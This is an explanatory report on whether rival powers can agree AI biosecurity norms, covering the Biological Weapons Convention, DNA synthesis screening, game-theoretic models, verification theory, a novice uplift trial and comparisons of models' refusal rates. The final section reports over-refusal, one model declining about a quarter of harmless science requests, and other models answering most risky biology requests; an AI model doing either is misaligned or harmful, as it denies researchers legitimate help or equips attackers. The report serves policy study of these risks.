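# Prospects for cooperation among major powers on biosecurity norms for artificial intelligence

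## Biological weapons law and AI in biology

Biosecurity norms for artificial intelligence are shared standards meant to stop people from using AI systems to cause harm with biology. They may be binding rules, political commitments or common practices among companies and laboratories. The subject is international because an outbreak that starts in one country can spread to all the others, so weak rules in one country endanger the rest. Cooperation is difficult because the countries with the most capable AI systems are rivals and regard those systems as a source of economic and military strength. Any agreement between them would build on existing law, which bans biological weapons, including those designed with AI's help.

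### The Biological Weapons Convention

The main legal instrument is the Biological Weapons Convention (the Convention), a treaty of only 15 articles that opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The Convention bans their possession as well. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes the Convention as the first multilateral treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

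Under Article I of the BWC, states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins whose kind or amount has no peaceful justification, such as preventing disease or protecting people against it. The same ban covers weapons and equipment for delivering them. The article does not list forbidden organisms. Legality depends on purpose, so the same culture may be lawful in a vaccine plant and unlawful in a weapons laboratory. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion, and its great advantage is that new technology does not make it outdated. At the Eighth Review Conference in 2016, the parties reaffirmed that Article I applies to all relevant scientific and technological developments, in the life sciences and in other fields, as UNODA's *Science and Technology* records. A working text from the Seventh Review Conference also treats any hostile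 use of biological agents as a violation of the article, although the article does not explicitly prohibit their use.

An agent designed with AI is therefore as illegal as any other, but the AI model itself is harder to classify. Article I concerns agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, and software for designing proteins does not fit comfortably under any of those headings, especially when its makers intend it for medicine. The purpose test is also hard for outsiders to apply, because research on defence against a disease can look much like research on spreading it.

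Under Article III, states may not transfer biological weapons to anyone, or in any way assist, encourage or induce anyone to make or acquire them. This rule is clear enough for a shipment of equipment but much less clear for an open-weight AI model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. The wording leaves unclear whether a government that allows such a publication "assists" someone who later misuses the model.

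The Convention binds states, and Article IV requires each party to adopt its own measures to prohibit and prevent what Article I forbids. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) stresses that each party chooses which measures to adopt. The Convention therefore applies to companies and individuals, such as AI developers and makers of synthetic DNA, only through national law, which varies a good deal. United Nations Security Council resolution 1540, from 2004, also requires states to adopt and enforce laws against the manufacture, acquisition or use of biological weapons by non-state actors, meaning people or groups not acting for a government, such as terrorist organisations.

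If one party suspects another, Article V commits both to consult, directly or through a wider meeting. Article VI allows a party to complain to the Security Council and request an investigation, with which all parties must cooperate. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto, so a complaint against one of them is unlikely to lead to an investigation.

Article X gives parties the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and commits them not to hamper one another's economic or technological development. Most modern biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes, and so are the AI systems biologists use. A norm that restricts access to those systems will meet the objection that it conflicts with Article X.

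By April 2026 the Convention had 189 states parties, the countries legally bound by it. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria had signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel had done neither. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190 states parties, but the United Nations and *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, both give 189. All five permanent members of the Security Council and all members of the European Union are parties. China joined in 1984. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are the depositaries, which formally receive new members' papers.

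Despite its near-universal membership, the Convention has very little institutional support. The treaty banning chemical weapons has an international organisation to implement it, while the Convention has a four-person office in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit, whose tasks are largely administrative (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). It has no inspectorate and no formal verification system through which states can check each other's compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, notes that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the potential to make biological weapons, which is one reason such a system is hard to build. Inspectors would find the same equipment in countries that comply with the treaty and in those that violate it.

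The parties instead have confidence-building measures, yearly disclosures that they agreed on in 1986 to reduce suspicion. Each state is supposed to report by 15 April on its high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants and relevant laws. As of September 2025, the highest number of reports in a single year was 113, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, so even in the best year about two in five parties sent nothing. None of the reporting categories deals specifically with AI.

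### AI systems used in biology

Discussions of AI and biological risk often conflate two kinds of system that differ in what they produce and who can use them. General language models, the technology behind chatbots, are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions on almost any subject, including biology. Biological AI tools are trained on biological data, and scientists use them to predict or design proteins or genomes. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research organisation RAND, the biologist Steph Guerra distinguishes the two by output, explaining that chatbots produce text while many of the biological tools produce DNA and RNA sequences. A layperson can ask a chatbot a question, but a designed sequence is of little use to someone who cannot judge it or work with it.

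AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks towards a goal with little supervision, make this division less clear. Scientists have begun to use them to search the literature, plan experiments and interpret data, and some developers are connecting them to laboratory equipment. An agent that operates specialised tools for its user could give a non-expert some of the benefits of expertise.

The distinction still matters for policy because the points of control differ. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can refuse requests or close accounts, but it loses both powers when it publishes the weights. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of American biosecurity, therefore makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and the synthesis of genetic material.

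Experts mainly worry that these systems will enable more people to cause harm and will make the worst possible harm more severe. Signatories of NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* warn that AI could lower the barriers for malicious actors by giving them knowledge and troubleshooting help, and could also "raise the ceiling" by making possible pathogens more dangerous than those in nature. Vogel, in *AI and Bio Threat Assessments*, links the first worry mainly to language models, which might raise the skills of a wider range of people, and the second to biological design tools. This pairing is useful but imprecise, since the scenario that most troubles NTI's signatories involves a sophisticated actor who already has skills and uses AI to go further.

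The signatories include George Church of Harvard, David Relman of Stanford, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University. They signed as individuals and do not commit any government, but the concern comes from scientists in China as well as the United States.

Measurements of how far AI has changed either risk go out of date quickly. University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-Enabled Biological Threats* summarises an assessment by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which judged that existing or near-term tools could design individual biomolecules, including toxins, but could not modify or create pathogens. In 2026, however, American researchers used AI to design new viruses. These infect bacteria, not people, so the result does not show that anyone can design a human pathogen, but the Academies'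 judgement no longer holds for viruses in general. The Academies also found that progress in design tools does not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a living thing, and that finding has held up better.

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, doubts that biological weapons would be worth having. He argues that they are easy to make but hard to use, because their effects are unpredictable and may rebound on the attacker, and that AI does not change this. His argument persuasively explains why governments hold back, but it applies less to a group that does not care whom it infects. His claim that the weapons are easy to make also fits poorly with the Academies' emphasis on practical bottlenecks. If the practical work is the hard part, it would be sensible to place controls there.

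### Synthesis screening

Biologists commonly order specific DNA or RNA sequences from specialised companies, which turn the digital design into physical material. In synthesis screening, the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. It then fills, delays or refuses the order. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the customer check as the harder of the two.

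Screening is attractive for AI policy because it works the same way whether a customer's design came from an American chatbot, a Chinese open-weight model or a textbook. AI developers have little reason to resist it, since the burden falls mostly on the synthesis companies. In June 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the United States to make screening compulsory.

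Companies that screen voluntarily hold roughly 80 per cent of the world's synthesis capacity, according to ChinaTalk. Two large companies with Chinese links, BGI Bio-Solutions and GenScript, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check both orders and customers. The same article says that about 34 per cent of the world's synthesis providers are in China. Because the first figure measures capacity and the second counts firms, it is unclear from them how much of the unscreened capacity is Chinese, but neither an American rule nor a Chinese one would cover the market alone. Neither country yet has a compulsory national system, and a few careless suppliers can undo much of the good that careful ones do. The signatories of the NTI statement also list screening among the defences that new AI design capabilities could weaken.

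### Four norms that states could agree

The most widely shared interest is keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors. Mint's opinion article *China and America must get serious about AI risk* argues that terrorists with advanced AI could threaten both countries, possibly with new biological weapons. Article IV and resolution 1540 provide the legal basis for cooperation, but states have not agreed on what their duties under these provisions require for AI. Open questions include whether developers must test models for dangerous biological knowledge before release, who may use the most capable biological tools, and when a developer should refrain from publishing a model's weights. The last question will be the most contentious because open publication is more common among Chinese developers, so a rule against it would affect China more than the United States.

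A norm on screening synthesis orders would be narrower and easier to state. Governments would require companies on their territory to check sequences and customers, ideally to a common standard, so that an order refused in one country is not filled in another. Each government could begin without waiting for the others. Outsiders could see whether a country has such a law, but not how diligently companies follow it.

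States could also promise to warn each other of incidents. The International Health Regulations of 2005 set out what governments must do about health emergencies that may cross borders, whatever their origin. But those rules concern disease, and a government may learn that someone has tried to use an AI system to prepare an attack, or has stolen a model with dangerous capabilities, weeks before anyone falls ill or even if no one ever does. The duty to consult in Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention offers a legal basis for sharing such news. A working arrangement would also need named contacts, an agreed definition of an incident, and some assurance that the recipient will not exploit the information, which intelligence services and companies both have reasons to withhold.

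The remaining norm would be a pledge not to use AI in state biological weapons programmes. It would add nothing legally, since Article I already bans these programmes whatever tools they use, but it could reassure rival governments. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) argues that perceptions of AI, more than its real capability, may drive the risk of biological weapons. A government that believes its rival is using AI to develop such weapons may start work of its own, even if the belief is false. However, this norm is also the hardest to verify, because defensive research may use the same models and data as a weapons programme. Without inspectors, the pledge would reassure a rival only about as far as the rival already trusted it.

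### Which powers matter

A state counts as a major power here if an agreement without it would be worth much less or be impossible. The United States and China qualify on both grounds. They lead in AI and have large biotechnology industries, and Lewis is surely right that an AI agreement without China would be of limited value. Russia's importance is more political than technological. It can veto Security Council action and block consensus in the Working Group, which the parties to the Convention set up in 2022 to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. At the conference that created the Working Group, Russia also left the Eastern European group of states and formed a new group with no other members. France and the United Kingdom also have vetoes, while the European Union can make law for a large market and funds part of the United Nations' work on the Convention. India's status is less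 settled; Lewis expects that it may want a seat.

He also warns that every additional participant makes agreement harder, so he would not start at the United Nations. A small group seems the better start for a pledge about state weapons programmes or a channel for confidential warnings. Synthesis screening is different because customers can place their orders in whichever country has the loosest checks. An agreement among a few governments would eventually have to include every country with a synthesis industry.

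## Theory of when rival states cooperate

Two governments can both recognise a danger and still fail to act on it, because the best choice for each depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, helps distinguish situations where rivals only need reassurance from those where they need a way to catch and punish cheating. Reassurance is much easier to provide, so the prospects for an agreement depend heavily on which situation the major powers are in.

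### A game about safeguards

Suppose two states each decide whether to require safeguards on AI models that could help someone misuse biology. To use illustrative numbers, a state loses 2 by requiring safeguards. If either state does not require them, each state loses 10, because attackers will use the unprotected models and the resulting outbreak will reach both countries.

| | State B safeguards | State B is lax |
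|---|---|---|
| **State A safeguards** | A: −2, B: −2 | A: −12, B: −10 |
| **State A is lax** | A: −10, B: −12 | A: −10, B: −10 |

Two of the four outcomes are stable, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its own choice alone. When both safeguard, a state that drops its safeguards saves 2 but loses 10. When both are lax, a state that adopts safeguards alone loses the 10 anyway, plus 2 for the safeguards. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both states prefer joint safeguards, but each will adopt them only if confident enough that the other will too. With these payoffs, a state should safeguard if it thinks its rival is more than 20 per cent likely to do so. A published law or credible test results might provide that much confidence.

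A lax state may also gain an amount g over a rival that safeguards, perhaps because its developers release products sooner. Its payoff is then −10 + g, compared with −2 if both safeguard. If g exceeds 8, laxity gives a state the higher payoff whatever its rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each state follows its own interest and gets −10, although both would get −2 if they safeguarded.

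Competition makes cooperation harder well before g reaches 8. The confidence a state needs in its rival is 2/(10 − g), which rises from 20 per cent when g is zero to 33 per cent when g is 4 and 67 per cent when g is 7. Two governments that would both gain from safeguards may therefore fail to adopt them because neither trusts the other enough.

Repetition makes cooperation more likely, even in the prisoner's dilemma. If g is 12, a state that abandons its safeguards gains 4 in the first round but loses 8 in every later round once its rival responds in kind. A government that cares about the future will keep its safeguards if it expects its rival to notice a lapse and react. Open-weight models are a harder case because nobody can recall published weights, so the two states cannot return to safety in a later round.

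The example also assumes that one lax state does as much harm as two. If each lax state instead added 5 to both states' losses, and gained no competitive advantage from being lax, a state would adopt safeguards whatever its rival did, since it would spend 2 to avoid losing 5. States therefore most need assurance about each other's safeguards when attackers can easily switch from one country's models to another's.

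### Why screening depends on its weakest link

Synthesis screening raises a similar problem, since a buyer refused by one company can try another. Suppose that 20 providers each miss a dangerous order 5 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The chance that all 20 catch the order is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one misses it is about 64 per cent. If every provider cuts its miss rate to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one miss falls to about 18 per cent.

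If two countries each have ten of the providers and only one country makes the improvement, the chance falls from 64 to 46 per cent. If the second country follows, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The second improvement lowers the chance by more than the first, so each government has a stronger reason to act if it expects the other to act, as in the assurance game.

The calculation is based on providers missing orders independently, which will not be exactly true. Companies that rely on the same database will tend to miss the same orders. If they always missed the same ones, the chance of a miss would be 5 per cent however many companies there were. The 64 per cent figure also depends on the buyer approaching every provider and on no provider warning the others after a refusal. If companies shared news of refusals, the chance of a miss could be much lower.

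Unequal screening standards, by contrast, give rival states a reason to cooperate, and they probably matter more. If one of 20 providers does no screening, the chance of a miss is 100 per cent, however careful the other 19 are. Even if that provider catches half of dangerous orders and the others miss only 1 per cent, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one provider will fill a given dangerous order. A government that wants to protect its own population may therefore gain more by helping a careless foreign company, even one in a rival state, than by perfecting screening at its domestic companies.

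### Transparency and security

Where a state could gain by cheating on an agreement, its rival will want to check that it is complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why checking is so often the obstacle to arms control. Building weapons is expensive, so rivals should usually prefer an agreement that leaves each of them as secure for less money. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why they seldom reach one, because a state could prove its good faith by letting inspectors in.

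Their answer is that inspectors learn too much. An agreement has to reveal enough for one side to detect cheating (the transparency requirement). It must not reveal so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage and prefers to exploit it (the security requirement). A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how best to attack it.

Coe and Vaynman formalise the argument as repeated bargaining between a state that might arm secretly and a rival that watches it. In slightly simplified notation, the first state will not cheat covertly if

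δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλW − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of having a deal, W is how much better off a cheating state is with new weapons than if it is punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ measures how much the state values the future. The left side is the benefit a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better monitoring raises τ and makes the condition easier to meet. Faster or more decisive weapons usually make it harder to meet.

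If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of it would always support a deal, however tempting the weapons. But when monitoring also exposes other secrets, the monitored state can safely allow only so much of it. An agreement that relies on inspection is then possible only if the other side needs no more monitoring than that.

The historical evidence comes from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq is the most relevant case because it had a biological programme. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even after suspending its weapons programmes by 1996, because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow the regime. American distrust was also reasonable, since Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years and outsiders learned of it only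 after a chance defection. Coe and Vaynman chose these cases and had to infer motives from incomplete records, so the evidence cannot establish how often the trade-off between verification and security is decisive, but it does show that the trade-off arises with very different weapons and governments.

They suggest some ways to ease it. The rivals could rely on a third party that reports only whether each is complying, although both would have to trust it to be impartial and keep secrets. Better sensors could let a state watch its rival without entering its territory. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, propose using AI to monitor compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, including through genomic surveillance for signs of unusual bioengineering. Such a system might find a suspicious organism, but it could not show by itself whether the organism's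 makers were working on a weapon or a vaccine.

### Dual-use technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that dual use alone cannot explain why states manage to limit some weapons but not others, because nearly all military technology has some civilian use. It proposes that two other properties explain the difference, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much inspectors would learn beyond whether a state is complying.

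Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But nuclear technology is isolated from most other activity, so states can admit inspectors without exposing much. Warships are the reverse, because they are used throughout a navy but observers can recognise their shape from a distance. Cooperation is hardest when a technology is widely used and its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone", because agreements would need intrusive inspections that states will not accept.

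*Dual Use Deception* classifies 24 weapons technologies, some of them in more than one period, and places biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement it finds there, and it regards the Convention's lack of verification as consistent with its theory. However, it gives modern biological and chemical technology the same ratings, with low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration, yet only chemical weapons have an intrusive verification system. The ratings alone cannot explain this difference, which is awkward for the theory, though the paper does not claim that technology determines the outcome.

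Under the theory, detection is a severe problem for state biological programmes because a small weapons programme can pass for medical research. AI may make detection harder by moving some of the design work from laboratories to computers. Disclosure looks more manageable because armed forces make little other use of biological weapons technology, so inspectors would learn little about tanks or missiles. They might, however, learn drug companies' trade secrets or which diseases a country's defences cannot yet handle. The chemical industry had similar commercial worries, and negotiators limited inspections to protect its secrets. Verification in biology is therefore difficult, but the theory does not rule it out.

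How strongly states are tempted to cheat depends on more than technology. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, weigh scientific advances against military usefulness and bureaucratic interests as reasons for governments to adopt biological weapons. If governments see little use for these weapons, less monitoring may be enough.

Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about AI itself, and expect efforts to control its military uses to face insurmountable difficulties. A military system may look like a civilian one until someone examines its inner workings, and the same technology will support many other weapons and products that a state wants to protect. To find out whether a company's model could assist a weapons programme, an inspector would probably need to test it without its safeguards, and would learn about its other abilities in the process.

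Their forecast fits some AI models better than others. A rival government can test an open-weight model without sending inspectors or asking permission. Because Chinese developers publish weights more often than American ones, the United States can probably learn more about China's models this way than China can learn about America's. Equal inspection rights would therefore require more new disclosure from American companies, which may make such rights harder to negotiate. Downloading an open model also does not show how a government is using it.

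As an alternative, the paper suggests that states regulate behaviour, whose effects others can observe, instead of possession of a capability. It acknowledges that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. For a pandemic, that is a very serious drawback. But some relevant behaviour is visible before anyone is harmed, including publishing a model's weights and passing a screening law. States are also less tempted to cheat on a norm meant to stop terrorists, since they do not ordinarily gain by leaving terrorists better equipped. The dead zone is therefore a stronger argument against a verified ban on military AI than against common safeguards for civilian models.

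### Technical work that rivals could share

Even without a treaty, rivals might work together on methods for making AI safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines the risks such work could pose to them. States might cooperate to manage a danger that none can control alone, avoid accidental escalation, or share costs. A leading state may even give a safety technology away, as when the United States shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s.

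The paper identifies four risks. Joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It could also help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information about other strategic technologies, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

The paper then judges four areas of work against each risk, choosing areas where cooperation has already begun or has prominent advocates. It rates research on verification mechanisms, which are technical ways to confirm claims about an AI system, favorably. These mechanisms generally confirm what a developer has already claimed, so working on them need not make models more capable. The work could still reveal details of computer hardware, and a partner could build in a hidden way to fake compliance. The paper suggests developing the tools in public and paying people to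 find flaws.

Protocols are also well suited to cooperation, because they mostly record what all sides already know. Examples include a common definition of an AI incident and agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk. Shared infrastructure is less suitable, because the same computers and software can serve many purposes. Joint evaluations of models' abilities may require partners to reveal how they draw out the most dangerous ones, and those techniques can also improve the models. Someone trying to build a dangerous system can also use a precise test as a target.

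Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals would find it less challenging to cooperate on verification research and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against the latter. This ranking is inconvenient for biosecurity because governments would most like to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and they single out evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as a source of sensitive information. Rivals could more safely agree on when developers should run such tests and whom they should tell about a bad result, while each keeps its test questions secret.

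The ranking is the authors' judgement. They did not measure the risks or compare them with the benefits of each kind of work. None of the institutions they list is Chinese or Russian, so they may misjudge what those governments would find threatening. Verification research is also much easier to cooperate on than verification itself, because scientists can design an inspection method together without either government agreeing to let the other use it.

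### Relative gains and shared safety

A sceptic could still doubt that the powers want to be safer together, since states may care more about doing better than their rivals than about doing well. *The Purposes of Arms Control (2018)* lists advantage alongside disarmament and stability as a purpose of arms control, and finds that policymakers have often pursued several of these purposes at once. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, goes further and ridicules the belief that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. If so, better monitoring would achieve little, because detection does not deter cheating unless a response follows.

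The safeguards game shows roughly how strong a state's desire for advantage must be before it abandons joint safeguards. Suppose each state adds to its own payoff w times its lead over its rival. When g is zero, a state will abandon the safeguards only if w exceeds 4, meaning it cares more than four times as much about its lead as about its own losses. When g is 4, w need only exceed two-thirds. Concern for relative position therefore harms cooperation most when laxity also brings a real competitive gain.

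In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that governments overestimate what they gain by weakening oversight of AI. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months, and argues that such a short lead cannot justify giving up safety. The harm from weaker oversight, including easier access to biological weapons, would fall on every country. His figures cover a period that ended by 2025, and a government may still value a short lead if it thinks the next few months will be decisive. Fast diffusion also weakens part of his case for cooperation, because safeguards in two leading countries will not protect anyone for long if developers elsewhere soon catch up without adopting them.

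His reply is strongest for narrow measures. A rule that slowed all AI development could put a state at a serious disadvantage against a rival, so g might be large. Screening DNA orders, or refusing to help with dangerous biology, creates a much smaller disadvantage and leaves most commercial and military uses of AI unaffected. The sceptics' objection is stronger against limits on state biodefence research or on the most capable general models, where a government may believe that restraint would leave it vulnerable.

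An analysis in War on the Rocks, an American online defence magazine, finds that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calmer ones, but warns that a mutual interest may not be enough. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leadership or during social unrest can make rivals more willing to reach an agreement. Some then accept light monitoring as a hedge, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

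## Tests of how much AI adds to biological risk

A government has little reason to limit AI for the sake of biosecurity unless AI makes a biological attack more likely or more deadly. Researchers test whether it does by measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Accepting limits jointly with a rival also makes little sense unless the rival's models endanger the government's own population. Researchers assess that danger by comparing how models from different countries respond to dangerous requests and by estimating how soon the abilities of the best models become available to everyone.

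### A laboratory trial with novices

Most tests of AI in biology put questions to a model and grade the answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people in a laboratory instead, in the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

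The primary measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

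The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of participants would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the success rate they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The null result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference. The trial is much better evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, since about 95 per cent of the people who had them failed.

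The rest of the data suggest a small benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 and 63 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

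After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success in a typical task by 1.42 (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86 per cent that AI helps at all. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The top of the interval is probably its most useful part for policy, because it indicates that a very large effect on a typical task is unlikely, at least for those models and users.

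These modest results contrast with those of written tests, on which leading models outperform experts. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that much of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching someone do the work.

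Some features of the trial probably make novices look more capable than they would be on their own. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, nobody had to combine the tasks into one project, and half the participants were from biological fields. The models also ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Other features have the opposite effect. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could not consult it outside the sessions, and developers have since released much stronger models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

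The trial also did not include trained scientists, who can judge a model's suggestions and discard the bad ones, so it offers little reassurance to a government that mainly fears a skilled group. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached a far more alarming conclusion than Hong and colleagues, arguing that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. But their evidence consists of examples of models' guidance, and good guidance was not enough for most of the novices in Boston. Both findings could be true if AI gives people the information they lack but not the practical skill.

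### Developers' own findings

Evidence about newer models comes largely from the companies that make them, which test each model before release against thresholds they set themselves. According to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics*, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it decided to "treat this launch as High capability in the Biological and Chemical domain". OpenAI applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution, without claiming to have proved that the model had reached it.

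*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises the companies' later judgements. OpenAI kept the High classification for GPT-5.5. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known kinds of biological weapon, and applied safeguards to match. Anthropic also judged that the model did not cross its higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns help for experts and the pursuit of novel weapons. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but took precautions anyway.

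All of these are self-assessments. The company chooses the tests, what counts as passing and how much to publish. It has a commercial interest in finding its product safe enough to sell, and perhaps some interest in making it sound powerful. Thresholds also differ between companies, so nobody can use them to rank the models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, concludes in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that chatbots can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because such tests are limited in what they can show. It nevertheless considers Anthropic largely justified in activating its stronger protections. That position is reasonable when the possible harm is very large and the downsides of caution are some lost business and some frustration among biologists.

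AI companies' actions may matter more for diplomacy than their publications. A company that turns customers away loses business, which makes its concern about biological risk more credible than a statement would. But a Chinese official cannot check the unpublished tests behind that decision, and may suspect that American companies exaggerate the danger to justify restrictions on their competitors.

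### Comparing models from different countries

Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at the American biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also compared 52 models from ten developers in the United States, China and France. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 requests, 398 of which concerned knowledge that models should withhold from the general public, either because it could contribute to a catastrophe or because only vetted researchers should have it. The other 144 were harmless, although some touched on sensitive subjects. The researchers put each request to each model ten times and recorded whether the model supplied the substance of what they asked for.

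Refusal rates for the 398 risky requests ranged from 5.6 to 96.4 per cent. The table shows some of these rates, with two figures for each model that the researchers retested on 2 July 2026.

| Model | Developer | Country | Risky requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | United States | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | United States | 80.2%, later 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | United States | 67.2%, later 52.3% |
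| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | OpenAI | United States | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | United States | 45.5%, later 73.5% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Z.ai | China | 33.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | Moonshot | China | Below 30% |
| Three Mistral models | Mistral | France | 9.1% to 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | DeepSeek | China | 5.6% |

A developer's nationality explains only part of the differences in refusal rates. The French models refused less than most of the Chinese ones in the table. No open-weight model refused even half of the risky requests, and Meta's American model Llama 3.3 refused less than 30 per cent, as did Kimi K2.5. American companies were also permissive until recently. Google's Gemini 2.5 series refused only about 9 to 12 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4 series 11 to 26 per cent.

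That history is mildly encouraging for a common norm, because it shows that a developer can greatly raise its refusal rate from one generation of models to the next. The repeated tests are less encouraging, because three of the four retested models had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points within weeks, and two of them had become more permissive. An agreement that relied on a single test before release would miss such changes.

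Stricter refusal can also obstruct ordinary science, which matters to countries that invoke their right to peaceful exchange under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model, answered only 76 per cent of the harmless requests, while most models answered more than 98 per cent. The harmless requests it refused were mainly on topics close to dangerous ones. Kimi K2.5 refused a few per cent of harmless requests while answering most of the risky ones. But stricter refusal does not always obstruct harmless work. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 points, its answers to harmless requests hardly changed.

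Even the strictest model offers society little protection from someone who can use a more permissive one. The most permissive model alone answered 95 per cent of the risky requests, and adding five others raised the share answered by at least one model only to 97.5 per cent. Synthesis screening has the same weakest-link problem. Unless the developers of permissive models become stricter, further caution by Anthropic or OpenAI will do little to reduce access to risky information, though it still matters wherever their models are better than the alternatives.

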